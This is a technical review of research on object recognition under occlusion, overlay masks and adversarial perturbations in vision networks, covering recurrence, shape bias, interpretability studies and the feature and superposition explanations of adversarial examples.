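In a feedforward network, signals pass through each layer once. A recurrent network also sends signals back to the same layer or an earlier one, so it can revise its first response. The brain has both kinds of connections. To find out when people need the recurrent connections, researchers use backward masking. They show a picture for a fraction of a second, then replace it with a high-contrast noise pattern that interrupts further processing.

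Tang and colleagues showed 21 people pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles for 25 to 150 milliseconds, often with only random parts of the object visible. Without backward masking, they were right 80% of the time when they could see about 35% of the object, and 59% of the time when they could see about 10%. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Backward masking greatly reduced accuracy for partly visible objects, but affected accuracy for whole objects only at the shortest display times.

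Tang and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the responses of several feedforward networks to whole objects, and tested them on the partial ones. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was less accurate than people whenever less than 40% of the object was visible, and newer networks such as ResNet50 also fell short of human accuracy. They then added recurrent connections to one of AlexNet's last layers, which pulled its activity towards patterns stored for whole objects. AlexNet's accuracy rose to 57%, close to that of people. When they interrupted this process after two steps by feeding in the noise pattern, accuracy was 37%.

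Rajaei and colleagues measured the delay in the brain with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity millisecond by millisecond. Fifteen people saw each picture for 34 milliseconds, and the researchers used a classifier to predict from their brain activity which object they had seen.

| | Object fully visible | 60% covered |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier first succeeds (ms after the picture appears) | 79 | 123 |
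| Classifier is most accurate (ms) | 139 | 199 |

With backward masking, the classifier could no longer identify the covered objects, but it still identified fully visible ones about as well as before. In a separate comparison, AlexNet matched people on fully visible objects but did much worse on covered ones. A ResNet with recurrent connections matched people on both.

The delay suggests that people use recurrent processing to recognize covered objects, but it doesn't show that a network needs recurrence to do so. Both teams note that a recurrent network running for a fixed number of steps is equivalent to a deeper feedforward one. Kang and colleagues compared 23 architectures on small pictures of overlapping clothes and bags, and a deep feedforward network did nearly as well as the best recurrent one. The number of successive processing steps predicted accuracy better than the number of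 weights did.

Recurrent networks also recognized the covered item better when they had to name the covering item first rather than afterwards. Feedforward networks benefited in the same way when they named the covering item at an earlier layer. Kang and colleagues then replaced a recurrent network's internal state with its state from a picture that had the same covered item but a different covering one. The network became worse at naming the covered item but not the covering one. This experiment, a form of activation patching, is good causal evidence that the network uses what it has computed about the covering item.

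An ordinary ImageNet classifier learns one label per photograph, so its training does little to teach it to identify an overlay separately. People in Zimmerli and colleagues' test also had unlimited time. Showing them the same overlaid pictures briefly, with backward masking, would test whether they need recurrent processing to see through half-transparent shapes. If this lowered their accuracy much more for overlaid pictures than for clear ones, they probably do need it.

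### Texture and shape

An overlay adds local detail to a picture but leaves the object's outline mostly visible, so a model that relies on local detail should be easier to mislead. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2018) tested a ResNet-50 on a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The model's three most probable labels were "Indian elephant" at 64%, "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 26% and "black swan" at 10%.

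Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues give scores of about 0.96 for adults, 0.90 for four-year-olds and typically 0.2 to 0.4 for neural networks. Naseer and colleagues found that transformers had a higher shape bias than convolutional networks of similar size. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that image-text models that answer in words tend to favour shape, and that the wording of the prompt can shift this preference.

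The shape bias score has serious weaknesses, as Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A model that gets the shape right for 8% of images and the texture for 2% has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are allowed. When convolutional networks could choose any ImageNet class, they named the shape for 4% of the conflict images and the texture for 21%. When the same networks could choose only the benchmark's own classes for the same images, the figures were 20% and 30%. Based on these averages, the shape bias would be 0.16 with all ImageNet classes and 0.40 with only the benchmark's classes.

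"Texture" may also be the wrong name for what convolutional networks use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed shape, texture or colour from images instead of putting them in conflict. They found that convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, and that newer training methods and architectures such as ConvNeXt and vision transformers reduced this dependence. The border of a circle or hexagon adds local shape to a picture.

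Training for a high shape bias is not a reliable remedy. Naseer and colleagues trained DeiT-S on images with altered textures and raised its shape bias to 0.93, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 52.5%. They also found that such training made models more vulnerable to optimised perturbations and common image damage.

Lu and colleagues got better results by imitating how human vision develops. They trained networks on pictures that began blurred, colourless and low in contrast, and became clearer over a simulated 25 years. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, they treated each picture as a sum of waves and removed those weaker than a threshold, which they lowered as training went on. On a dataset of 1.5 million images, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63%. One version of the new training raised these to 0.70 and 65%, and another reached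 a shape bias of 0.90 with somewhat lower accuracy.

The contrast filter accounted for most of the increase in shape bias, raising it to 0.73 on its own, while blur alone raised it only to 0.41. The trained networks were also more robust to noise, blur and simulated bad weather. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) similarly reports better robustness to image damage after training on videos with gradually improving colour and sharpness.

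A second test by Lu and colleagues is closer to the overlay problem. It used scenes whose contents were arranged to form a larger abstract shape, so the model had to find that shape among the details of the scene. The developmental ResNet-50 named the shape in 36% of images, while an ordinary ResNet-50 did so in 9%. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered textures reached only 14%, despite its high shape bias. GPT-4o reached 15% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21%, though both are now old models.

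None of these tests used half-transparent masks. Lu and colleagues' training removes weak waves, but such a mask can be one of the strongest patterns in the picture. A network could therefore learn to ignore faint texture and still be misled by bold hexagons.

### What a network learns from training on overlays

Zimmerli and colleagues took a ResNet50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained three copies of it further. Training lasted three passes through the data, with a mask at opacity 64 on half the images. The first copy's masks were all four-by-four grids of triangles, each with a smaller triangle inside, in one colour scheme. The second copy's masks used the same grid in two colour schemes. The third copy's masks used both colour schemes and random combinations of shape, grid size and nesting. The copies' accuracy on clean photographs was 75% to 77%, compared with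 80% for the original network.

A copy of ResNet50 given extra training on one mask in one colour scheme came close to people in the ten-class test. At opacity 128, this training closed about nine-tenths of the accuracy gap between the original ResNet50 and people. The training mask had four triangles per row, while the test mask had seven hexagons per row and twice the opacity. The training did not change the architecture, so a lack of recurrent connections cannot be the main reason the original network failed on these masks.

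The three copies also coped with other changes to the pattern:

- **Shape:** Masks made of five-sided and 20-sided shapes had attack success rates below 16% against all three copies, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% against the original.
- **Scale:** Grids with three and ten triangles per row gave similar results.
- **Rotation:** Turning the grid by 45 degrees made little difference. This was an easy test, because the rotated mask left part of the image uncovered and misled even the original network on only 25.8% of images.

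New colours caused more errors. The copy trained on one colour scheme did worse on the other two. The copies trained on two schemes did better, but they also made more errors on the third, which no copy had seen. On two masks that combined the unseen colours with new shapes and grid sizes, the copy with the most varied training beat the others by 18%.

A network that had learned to separate layers in general should cope with new mask colours, because the calculation of opacity works for any colour. Zimmerli and colleagues found that the network coped with new shapes, sizes, angles and opacities but not with new colours. This is what we would expect if it had learned to discount shifts towards a few familiar colours. Whatever its opacity, a mask shifts the pixels under it towards its own colour, so under a red shape they all become redder. The network cannot just be ignoring pixels of particular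 colours, because a half-transparent mask looks different over every part of a photograph, and its colours change again when the opacity doubles.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The network might instead separate layers in a way that works only for colours like those in its training. The better results after more varied training fit either explanation. Testing the network on unmasked objects in the mask's own colours could distinguish the two. If the network discounts those colours everywhere, it should recognize such objects less well than the original network does. If it has learned to separate layers, it should lose little accuracy, because there is no layer to remove.

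Training on masks in hundreds of random colours might teach a model a more general ability, but this too would need testing on other kinds of occluder. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) found that models able to handle a constant mask could still fail when real objects blocked the view.

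## What changes inside the network when the image is perturbed?

In a vision transformer, an optimised perturbation hardly changes the first three layers, but by the last three the class token resembles that of a different picture. Yet damping selected neurons in the first layer alone restores most of the correct labels. Researchers have described the early detectors that periodic noise and overlay masks should excite, but no published study seems to have traced that excitation through to a wrong label.

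### What the early layers detect

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is the network that labelled the panda "gibbon", and its early layers are the best described of any vision network. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 neurons of its first five layers into families, where a neuron means one filter and its responses at every position. They based the families on the images that excited each neuron most and the weights connecting it to its neighbours. They studied some neurons in depth and others for only a few minutes, so some families are more certain than others.

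The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes of one orientation and width. The Gabor filters nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights. In the second layer, "complex Gabor" neurons add the outputs of each pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. They are also fairly insensitive to the edge's exact position. The third layer has detectors for lines, small curves, corners and textures, which also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their patterns.

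The fourth layer contains 15 neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture or blur on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) traces them to two groups of neurons in the layer below, one for high frequencies and one for low. A detector for fine texture on the left adds the high-frequency responses on its left and subtracts those on its right, and does the opposite with low-frequency responses. Similar detectors exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet-50, about a third of the way through each network.

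These detectors help the network find where objects end, because a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. Of the 20 neurons in the next layer that depend on them most, eight help detect boundaries. One of these eight combines the detectors' output with signals for edges, colour contrasts and line ends.

### A grating excites detectors everywhere

A filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 can stand in for a Gabor filter. At a single edge where brightness rises by 40 levels, it gives 40 at two neighbouring positions and 0 elsewhere. Now replace the edge with a wave that rises and falls by 10 levels and repeats every 8 pixels, or 28 times across a 224-pixel image. Over one cycle, the filter gives

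14, 10, 0, −10, −14, −10, 0, 10

The network sets the negative values to zero, but the filter's opposite, with weights 1, 0 and −1, responds at exactly those positions. A complex Gabor neuron that adds the two gets

14, 10, 0, 10, 14, 10, 0, 10

If the neuron also adds a second pair shifted by two pixels, the gaps disappear and it responds at every position, with a result that alternates between 14 and 20.

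Across one row of the image, the responses of the first pair add up to about 1,900 for the wave and 80 for the edge, even though the wave's crests and troughs differ by only half as much as the two sides of the edge. The imbalance would be smaller in a real photograph, which has many edges. But the example shows how a faint grating can produce a large total response, and how adding opposite filters turns a wave into a nearly constant signal that later averaging does not remove.

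A uniform grating should make boundaries harder for the high-low frequency detectors to detect, because it adds fine texture to both sides. Suppose an object's texture has strength 3, the background has none, and the grating has strength 4. Unrelated patterns combine roughly as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the two sides now have strengths of 5 and 4. The difference falls from 3 to 1, which leaves the detector with less evidence of a boundary. An overlay mask should also create false evidence, because the borders of its shapes supply the edges and colour contrasts that boundary neurons respond to.

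These are predictions from the detectors' wiring, and the available measurements test only parts of them. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (2018) measured the tuning of individual channels with sine gratings and averaged each channel's response over the whole image. The gratings had no photograph beneath them, so the experiment could not show how gratings affect object recognition.

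Yin and colleagues did add waves to photographs. They measured how far each wave moved the activations at five depths of a CIFAR-10 network, from the first convolution to the logits:

change at layer h = average over images of ‖z_h(clean) − z_h(perturbed)‖

Here z_h is the output of layer h. The resulting heat maps show how strongly each layer reacts to each frequency, but not which features changed or whether those changes caused the errors. A layer's output could change a lot in directions that don't affect the rest of the network.

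### From the first layer to the last in a transformer

The most detailed comparison of clean and perturbed images covers optimised perturbations. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), Islam, Chacko and colleagues made 500 pairs of clean and perturbed photographs for a ViT-B, which has 12 layers numbered 0 to 11. They altered each photograph slightly until its final class-token vector nearly matched that of a randomly chosen target photograph.

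In layers 0 to 2, the class tokens of the clean and perturbed photographs had a high cosine similarity. Their similarity fell gradually in layers 3 to 8 and sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the perturbed photograph's class token approached the target's, as the attack was designed to make it do. The vectors for individual patches changed in a similar way. In layers 0 to 2, 80% to 100% of them had a similarity of at least 0.8 to their clean versions.

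Islam and colleagues also looked for the neurons involved. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which approximates how much the output would change if the activation fell to zero. For each patch, they listed the most important neurons for the clean image and for the perturbed one. They called a neuron "adversarial" if it appeared only on the perturbed image's list. They repeated this for lists of the top 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of neurons.

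Few neurons in layers 0 to 2 met this definition. In layers 3 to 8, the share reached 30% to 40% with the longer lists. It peaked at 60% to 70% in the later layers with the 2% list, then dropped sharply at the end of the network.

It is unclear what total these percentages refer to. If a list contains 2% of the layer's neurons, at most 2% can be new for any one patch. The figures may count every neuron that is new for at least one patch, which would explain why they grow with the length of the list. In that case, "40% affected" would mean that many different neurons matter somewhere in the image, not that 40% of the layer changes at once. Islam and colleagues also did not repeat the analysis with random noise of the same size, so some of the changes in the lists may have nothing to do with the attack.

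### Damping the first layer

A comparison like this cannot show where the error starts, so Islam and colleagues also changed the network's activations. They used one set of image pairs to find adversarial neurons, then multiplied those neurons' activations by a small factor, usually 0.1, while the network classified other images. Accuracy rose from 0% to 71.6% on images from the matching attack and fell only from 88.0% to 85.7% on clean images.

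Damping neurons in layer 0 alone gave high accuracy, and including more layers added little. Damping only the last layers left accuracy near zero. The small early change therefore seems necessary for the error, and by the late layers it seems to have spread too far for this method to undo. Cosine similarity barely reflected the early change's importance, because a small change can have a large effect if it lies in a direction that later layers amplify.

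The experiment is weaker evidence that these particular neurons cause the error. An optimised perturbation is precisely fitted to the network's gradient, and almost any disturbance might spoil that fit. In the same study, a defence that adds random noise to the image raised accuracy under the matching attack to 45.8% without targeting any neurons. Damping also did little against FGSM, a less finely tuned, one-step attack. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 72.3%, well below the 88.0% on clean images.

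Damping the same number of randomly chosen neurons in layer 0 would be a better control. If accuracy stayed near zero under that control, the selected neurons would have a special role. Another test would be to compute new perturbations against the damped network, since those in the study appear to have targeted the original one. The selected neurons do not seem to be tied to particular classes, since damping those found with Imagenette's ten classes raised accuracy to 71.0% on a separate set of 100 ImageNet classes.

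### Reading the layers with a lens and a dictionary

Importance scores can pick out a neuron without showing what it represents. One method that helps with this is the logit lens, which applies the network's final classifier to the class token after an earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there. For a panda behind a grid, it might give "fence" after layer 6 and "panda" after layer 10. The lens can miss information that an early layer holds in a form the final classifier cannot use, so evidence of a panda may be present before the layer at which "panda" first appears.

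Sparse autoencoders deal with a different problem. Because of superposition, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activation vector z as a longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs z from the list:

f = ReLU(W_E z), reconstruction = W_D f

Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖reconstruction − z‖² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)

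The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. A larger λ gives a shorter but less accurate description.

The method can find features that no single neuron shows. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied it to the network's early layers and found curve detectors for orientations missing from the known family of curve neurons. The list of neuron families by Olah and colleagues therefore leaves out some of the network's features.

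In later layers, features can correspond to objects. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, turned the 768 numbers for each patch in a CLIP ViT-B/16 into 49,152 possible features. A "hen" feature was active in the relevant parts of two photographs of hens, while "net" and "yellow" features were each active in only one. CLIP can thus represent a hen and a net with separate features. An overlay might still cause an error if the classifier gives the "net" feature too much weight, or if the overlay weakens the "hen" feature.

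### Blur, noise and fine-tuning

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used both methods to study a ViT-B/16 before and after further training on damaged photographs. The damage was Gaussian blur and random noise, not perturbations optimised against the model, though they call the training adversarial. They trained separate copies of the model on three strengths of each type of damage.

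The original model classified 64.9% of new blurred photographs correctly, compared with 75.3% for the copy trained on the strongest blur. The correct class was among the original model's ten highest-scoring classes for 90.3% of these photographs, so its output usually contained some evidence for the correct class even when another class scored highest. Training on one type of distortion, blur or noise, did not help with the other.

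In a logit lens analysis, the original and fine-tuned models gave the correct class similar probabilities in the early layers. In the middle to late layers, the models fine-tuned on the most heavily damaged images gave it higher probabilities than the original did. Among images for which a model chose the correct class at some layer, fine-tuned models chose it earlier on average, especially for blur. This suggests that the improvement becomes visible in the middle to late layers, but Gao and colleagues did not alter those layers to test whether they caused it.

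They also measured how widely each patch spreads its attention, using entropy:

H = −Σⱼ Aⱼ ln Aⱼ

Aⱼ is the share of attention that goes to patch j. The entropy, H, is 0 if all attention goes to one patch and ln 4, or about 1.39, if it is divided equally among four. The difference in entropy between clean and damaged images changed sign between the early and later layers. It is unclear which images had higher entropy in which layers, because the paper's explanations of the early layers and of the blur results imply opposite orders of subtraction. It is clearer that fine-tuning on blur reduced the difference. For noise, the original model differed from the fine-tuned ones mainly around layers 2 to 5.

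Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the second-to-last layer of each model and compared the features of each patch before and after blurring. Surprisingly, the similarities had almost the same distribution in the original model and in the copy fine-tuned on the strongest blur. Blur apparently disturbed the patch features just as much after fine-tuning, even though the model made fewer mistakes.

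One explanation is that fine-tuning changed how the model uses its features more than it changed the features themselves. This would fit the logit lens results. The lens reads the class token, while the comparison of features covered the patches, so the class token could have become better at collecting evidence from patches whose features had changed little.

The test does not establish this, because it compared clean and blurred images within each model. Blur could disturb the two models' features to the same degree even if those features were quite different. A stronger test would match the two models' features directly, or move the fine-tuned model's attention weights into the original model and see whether accuracy on blurred images improves.

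Lim and colleagues provide some support from another kind of adaptation. They studied versions of CLIP that other researchers had adapted to new tasks by adding a few trainable vectors to the input. Most of the improvement came from new links between existing features and the task's classes. Removing selected features strongly affected the model's predictions, so the features influence the answer. However, this method leaves CLIP's own weights fixed, which gives the model less opportunity to form new features than ordinary fine-tuning does.

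### An extra filter for a perturbed bird

Another approach is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for circuits in a small CIFAR-10 network with 72 filters. They set each filter to zero in turn, and kept it at zero if the score for the correct class stayed within a fixed distance of the full network's score.

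The ordinary version of the procedure checked the score only on three sample images. The provable version used software that proves mathematical statements about networks, and removed a filter only if the score would stay close to the full network's for every possible change of up to 0.015 per colour value, or about 4 of 255 levels. The ordinary circuits had 16 filters on average, but only 46.5% of those circuits stayed close to the full network over that whole range. All the provable circuits did, with an average of 19 filters.

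For one picture of a bird, both circuits kept the same three filters in the first layer, and the provable circuit kept a fourth. The perturbation was concentrated below the bird, where the three shared filters gave negative or near-zero responses and the fourth gave a strong positive one. Hadad and colleagues suggest that the fourth filter helps stabilise the signal in the perturbed area, but present this only as an illustration.

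The study removed filters, which gives causal evidence about which ones the guarantee depends on. The explanation of what the fourth filter does is based only on where it was active. The result also depends on the order of removal, because a filter may become essential only after another that could serve the same function is gone.

The provable circuit is "robust" only in the sense that it gives nearly the same score as the full network for every small perturbation, including any that make the full network wrong. The fourth filter may therefore help the circuit reproduce the network's reaction to a perturbation without making that reaction more accurate.

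A circuit found on clean images can leave out parts that matter once the images change. In a digit classifier with 34 neurons, the provable circuits needed about 15 when each pixel could change by 0.005, and 29 when it could change by 0.05.

### Tracing a grating or a mask to the wrong label

The closest work to an intervention study of an overlay deals with written words. CLIP can mislabel an object when someone adds the name of something else to the picture. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) changed the activity of about 0.02% of CLIP's neurons to produce unusually large activations at the patches containing the text, which hid the text from later layers. This worked about as well against the attack as covering the text's pixels, which cut the attack's success rate from 50.5% to 7.6%.

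This is good evidence that the activations at the text patches cause the error. But the method hides everything in those patches, including any part of the object. A repeating mask can overlap almost every patch, so hiding them all would leave almost nothing to recognise.

Activation patching could separate the pattern from the object more precisely. GoogLeNet would suit a test of periodic noise because researchers have already described many of its early neurons. The experimenter would choose a wave that changes many of the network's labels, and photographs that it labels correctly until that wave is added. During the perturbed run, the experimenter would take the neurons tuned to the wave's frequency and orientation and replace their activations with those from the clean run. Replacing a whole layer would be uninformative because everything after it would automatically match the clean run.

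Suppose the correct class leads the wrong one by 6 in the clean run and trails by 2 in the perturbed run. If patching gives it a lead of 4, the recovered share is (4 + 2)/(6 + 2), or 75%. Patching should recover far less when applied to the same number of neurons with other tuning whose activations changed just as much. The reverse test would copy the wave-tuned neurons' activations from the perturbed run into the clean run. If this produces the wrong label, those activations are enough to cause the error.

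Two smaller edits would test the predictions about gratings. The first would subtract only the rise in each tuned neuron's average activation and leave its ripples in place. If the correct label returned, the constant signal would be the main cause of the error. The second would restore only the high-low frequency detectors, to measure how much of the error comes from lost boundaries.

An overlay needs a comparison image other than the clean photograph, because copying activations from the clean photograph would remove the mask's edges and restore the object's contrast at the same time. The experimenter could instead cover the photograph with a plain veil that lowers the object's contrast as much as the mask does, then copy only the edge and boundary features from the veiled run. This would remove the mask's false edges while leaving the object faint. If this restored the label, the false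 edges would be the main problem. If it did not, the experimenter would next copy the object's own features from the clean run to test whether the mask had weakened them too much.

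## Do overlapping features or fragile cues in the data cause the errors?

Overlapping features and fragile cues probably both contribute to the errors that optimised perturbations cause, and either can produce such errors without the other. The fragile-cue explanation is that training images contain faint cues that predict the label, and networks learn these cues even though people don't use them. The overlap explanation is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so small pushes on many features can add up to a large false signal in another. The evidence from ordinary image classifiers is stronger for fragile cues, because most of the causal evidence for overlapping features comes from toy networks. Neither explanation accounts well for overlay masks.

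### Faint cues that predict the label

Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using 10,000 measurements of each picture. Each measurement averages 0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, but it varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, so a single measurement is almost useless. The sum of all 10,000 measurements averages 200 for cats and −200 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right answer for about 98% of pictures.

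Now an attacker lowers every measurement of each cat picture by 0.04, a twenty-fifth of the normal variation. The average sum drops from 200 to −200, and the classifier labels about 98% of the cats as dogs.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call a property like this sum a non-robust feature. Let y be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is non-robust if the worst allowed perturbation δ removes that advantage:

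average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≤ 0

In the example, the average is 200 without a perturbation and −200 with the worst one. Ilyas and colleagues argue that optimised perturbations work by changing such features. The features are real regularities in the data, and training a network only for accuracy doesn't penalise using them. The definition doesn't mention people, so the claim that people don't rely on the same features is a separate one.

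### Training on the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 photographs. For each training image, they picked a class at random and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network output that class. They then relabelled the perturbed image with that class. About nine in ten of the new labels look wrong to a person. For example, a picture of a dog might have the label "cat".

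They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels. It got about 63% right, where guessing would give 10%. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about the new classes that is also present in ordinary photographs.

A stricter version always moved the label to the next class in the list, so every aeroplane was labelled "automobile". A network that learned from the visible objects would then call every aeroplane in the test an automobile. The new network still labelled about 44% of the test photographs correctly.

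Not every optimised perturbation contains information that helps a network classify ordinary photographs. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) computed perturbations that misled one network but not others trained on the same data. A new network trained on the perturbed images, after they were relabelled, learned almost nothing that helped with ordinary ones. So some perturbations seem to exploit a quirk of a single network.

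*Adversarial Examples are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile cues are. They helped networks trained with labels, but did much less for networks that learned in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images. The cues may therefore be shortcuts that suit one kind of training. The study also tested networks trained normally on images that Ilyas and colleagues had altered to contain mainly robust features. These networks mostly failed against a stronger combination of attacks, so removing fragile cues in this way does not make a network reliably robust.

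### How small overlaps add up

The explanation based on superposition starts with how a network reads a feature from a layer. Suppose the layer's activation vector h is a sum of feature directions fᵢ, each of length 1 and multiplied by its strength aᵢ. Reading feature j means taking the dot product of h with its direction:

fⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (fᵢ · fⱼ), summed over all other features i

The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference. If all the directions were at right angles, the interference would be zero.

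Suppose 100 other features each overlap the target by 0.1, and an attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Each adds 0.005 to the target, so together they add 0.5. If the same changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel and typically shift the target by about 0.05.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains that a network can learn to ignore interference of the usual size by subtracting a small constant from the feature's activation and setting negative results to zero. A constant of 0.2 would remove the random shift of 0.05 but leave 0.3 of the attacker's 0.5. This false activation then enters the next layer, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again.

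In Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation, many tiny pixel changes similarly add up in one unit. The superposition account applies this reasoning to features and adds that the network is vulnerable because it has too few dimensions to keep its features separate.

### Toy networks with too few dimensions

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on a kind of miniature network introduced by Anthropic (2022) in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network receives 100 numbers, each standing for one feature, compresses them into 20 hidden units, and tries to rebuild the original 100:

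h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

When most features are absent from most inputs, they rarely interfere with one another, so the network packs more of them into the hidden units. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 of these networks, varying how often each feature appeared from every input to a tenth of inputs. They then changed each input by up to 10% of the average input's length, in the direction that most increased the reconstruction error.

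Networks with more features per hidden unit were more vulnerable. With the type of attack used in the 2022 work, the correlation was about 0.99. With Gorton and Lewis's own attack, the one clear exception was that vulnerability dipped where features shared a dimension in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

The networks trained on sparser data were also tested on sparser data, so this experiment changes the inputs as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparse inputs should make the attack harder, which would hide the effect rather than create it. They also tested the reverse direction by training networks adversarially on data of the same sparsity, which reduced the number of features per hidden unit. In one pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Some robust networks resisted attacks better than expected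 from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters too.

Researchers have no direct way to set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network. Gorton and Lewis therefore took ResNet18 networks that others had adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths, and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. With the same number of active features allowed, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. (The layer sizes given in the paper, 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50, so the description of the network may contain an error.)

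Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition, and write that they can't think of another cause. But adversarial training might also teach a network to ignore fine detail, which would make its activations simpler and easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap.

They also found that, in the network's last stage, clean images activated 126 autoencoder features on average and PGD images activated 351, as we would expect if the attack works through many features at once. But FGSM images activated only 128, so any errors that FGSM caused apparently did not depend on this increase. It is also unclear how much of the increase is specific to attacks, because there was no comparison with random noise of the same size.

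### Predicting the best perturbation

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) derives what the attack should look like. The paper's toy network receives one group of numbers per class and has to identify the group with the largest sum. Because this rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct answer after each perturbation and discard cases where it had changed.

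The network multiplies the input by a matrix W to compress it into m dimensions, then reads the score of class c with a vector w_c. A perturbation δ changes the lead of the target class t over the source class s by

(w_t − w_s) · Wδ

For a fixed total squared change, the largest increase comes from

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In the trained networks, the inputs for each class point in roughly the same direction as that class's readout vector. The attack therefore changes each class's inputs in proportion to that class's overlap with w_t − w_s.

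Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has the direction (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 moves along (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its overlap with that movement is zero, and the attack doesn't change its inputs. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71), its overlap is −1.41, compared with −1 for class 1 and 1 for class 2. The largest part of the perturbation then falls on class 3, even though it is neither the old label nor the new one. This looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know how the network arranged its classes.

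PGD found almost exactly the perturbations that the formula predicts. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations had a similarity of zero. This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the formula is the gradient of the target's lead and PGD follows a closely related gradient. PGD and the formula would also agree in a linear network without superposition.

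The controls are better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the correct one. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steeply:

| Accuracy under attack (%) | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
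|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

In another control, they kept one class's direction at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

The formula also suggests why a perturbation computed for one network can mislead another. Rotating all of a network's internal directions together doesn't change their overlaps, so the most effective perturbation stays the same. Two networks that arrange their features alike should therefore fail on the same perturbations.

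Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations in the training data to control how networks arranged seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle, with neighbours often active together, the networks arranged them almost identically and 98% transferred. An earlier version of the paper reported 18%, 32% and 94%, so the exact figures are less certain than the trend.

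Images perturbed to mislead one network can also mislead another, but this transfer does not favour superposition over fragile cues, because either could explain it. Networks place features that often occur together so that they interfere little. Strong correlations leave fewer good arrangements, so separate networks may settle on similar ones. Networks trained on similar photographs should also learn similar fragile cues, which is how Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer.

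### Interference in image classifiers

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores in vision transformers, ResNet-50s and MLP-Mixers (which combine image patches without attention). For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation raised or lowered each class score, and compared the pattern of changes with the one predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They excluded the source and target classes from this comparison.

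The correlation was 0.89 in a CIFAR-10 transformer with two dimensions for its ten classes. In that model, an attack that made it classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. The other two architectures showed the same trend.

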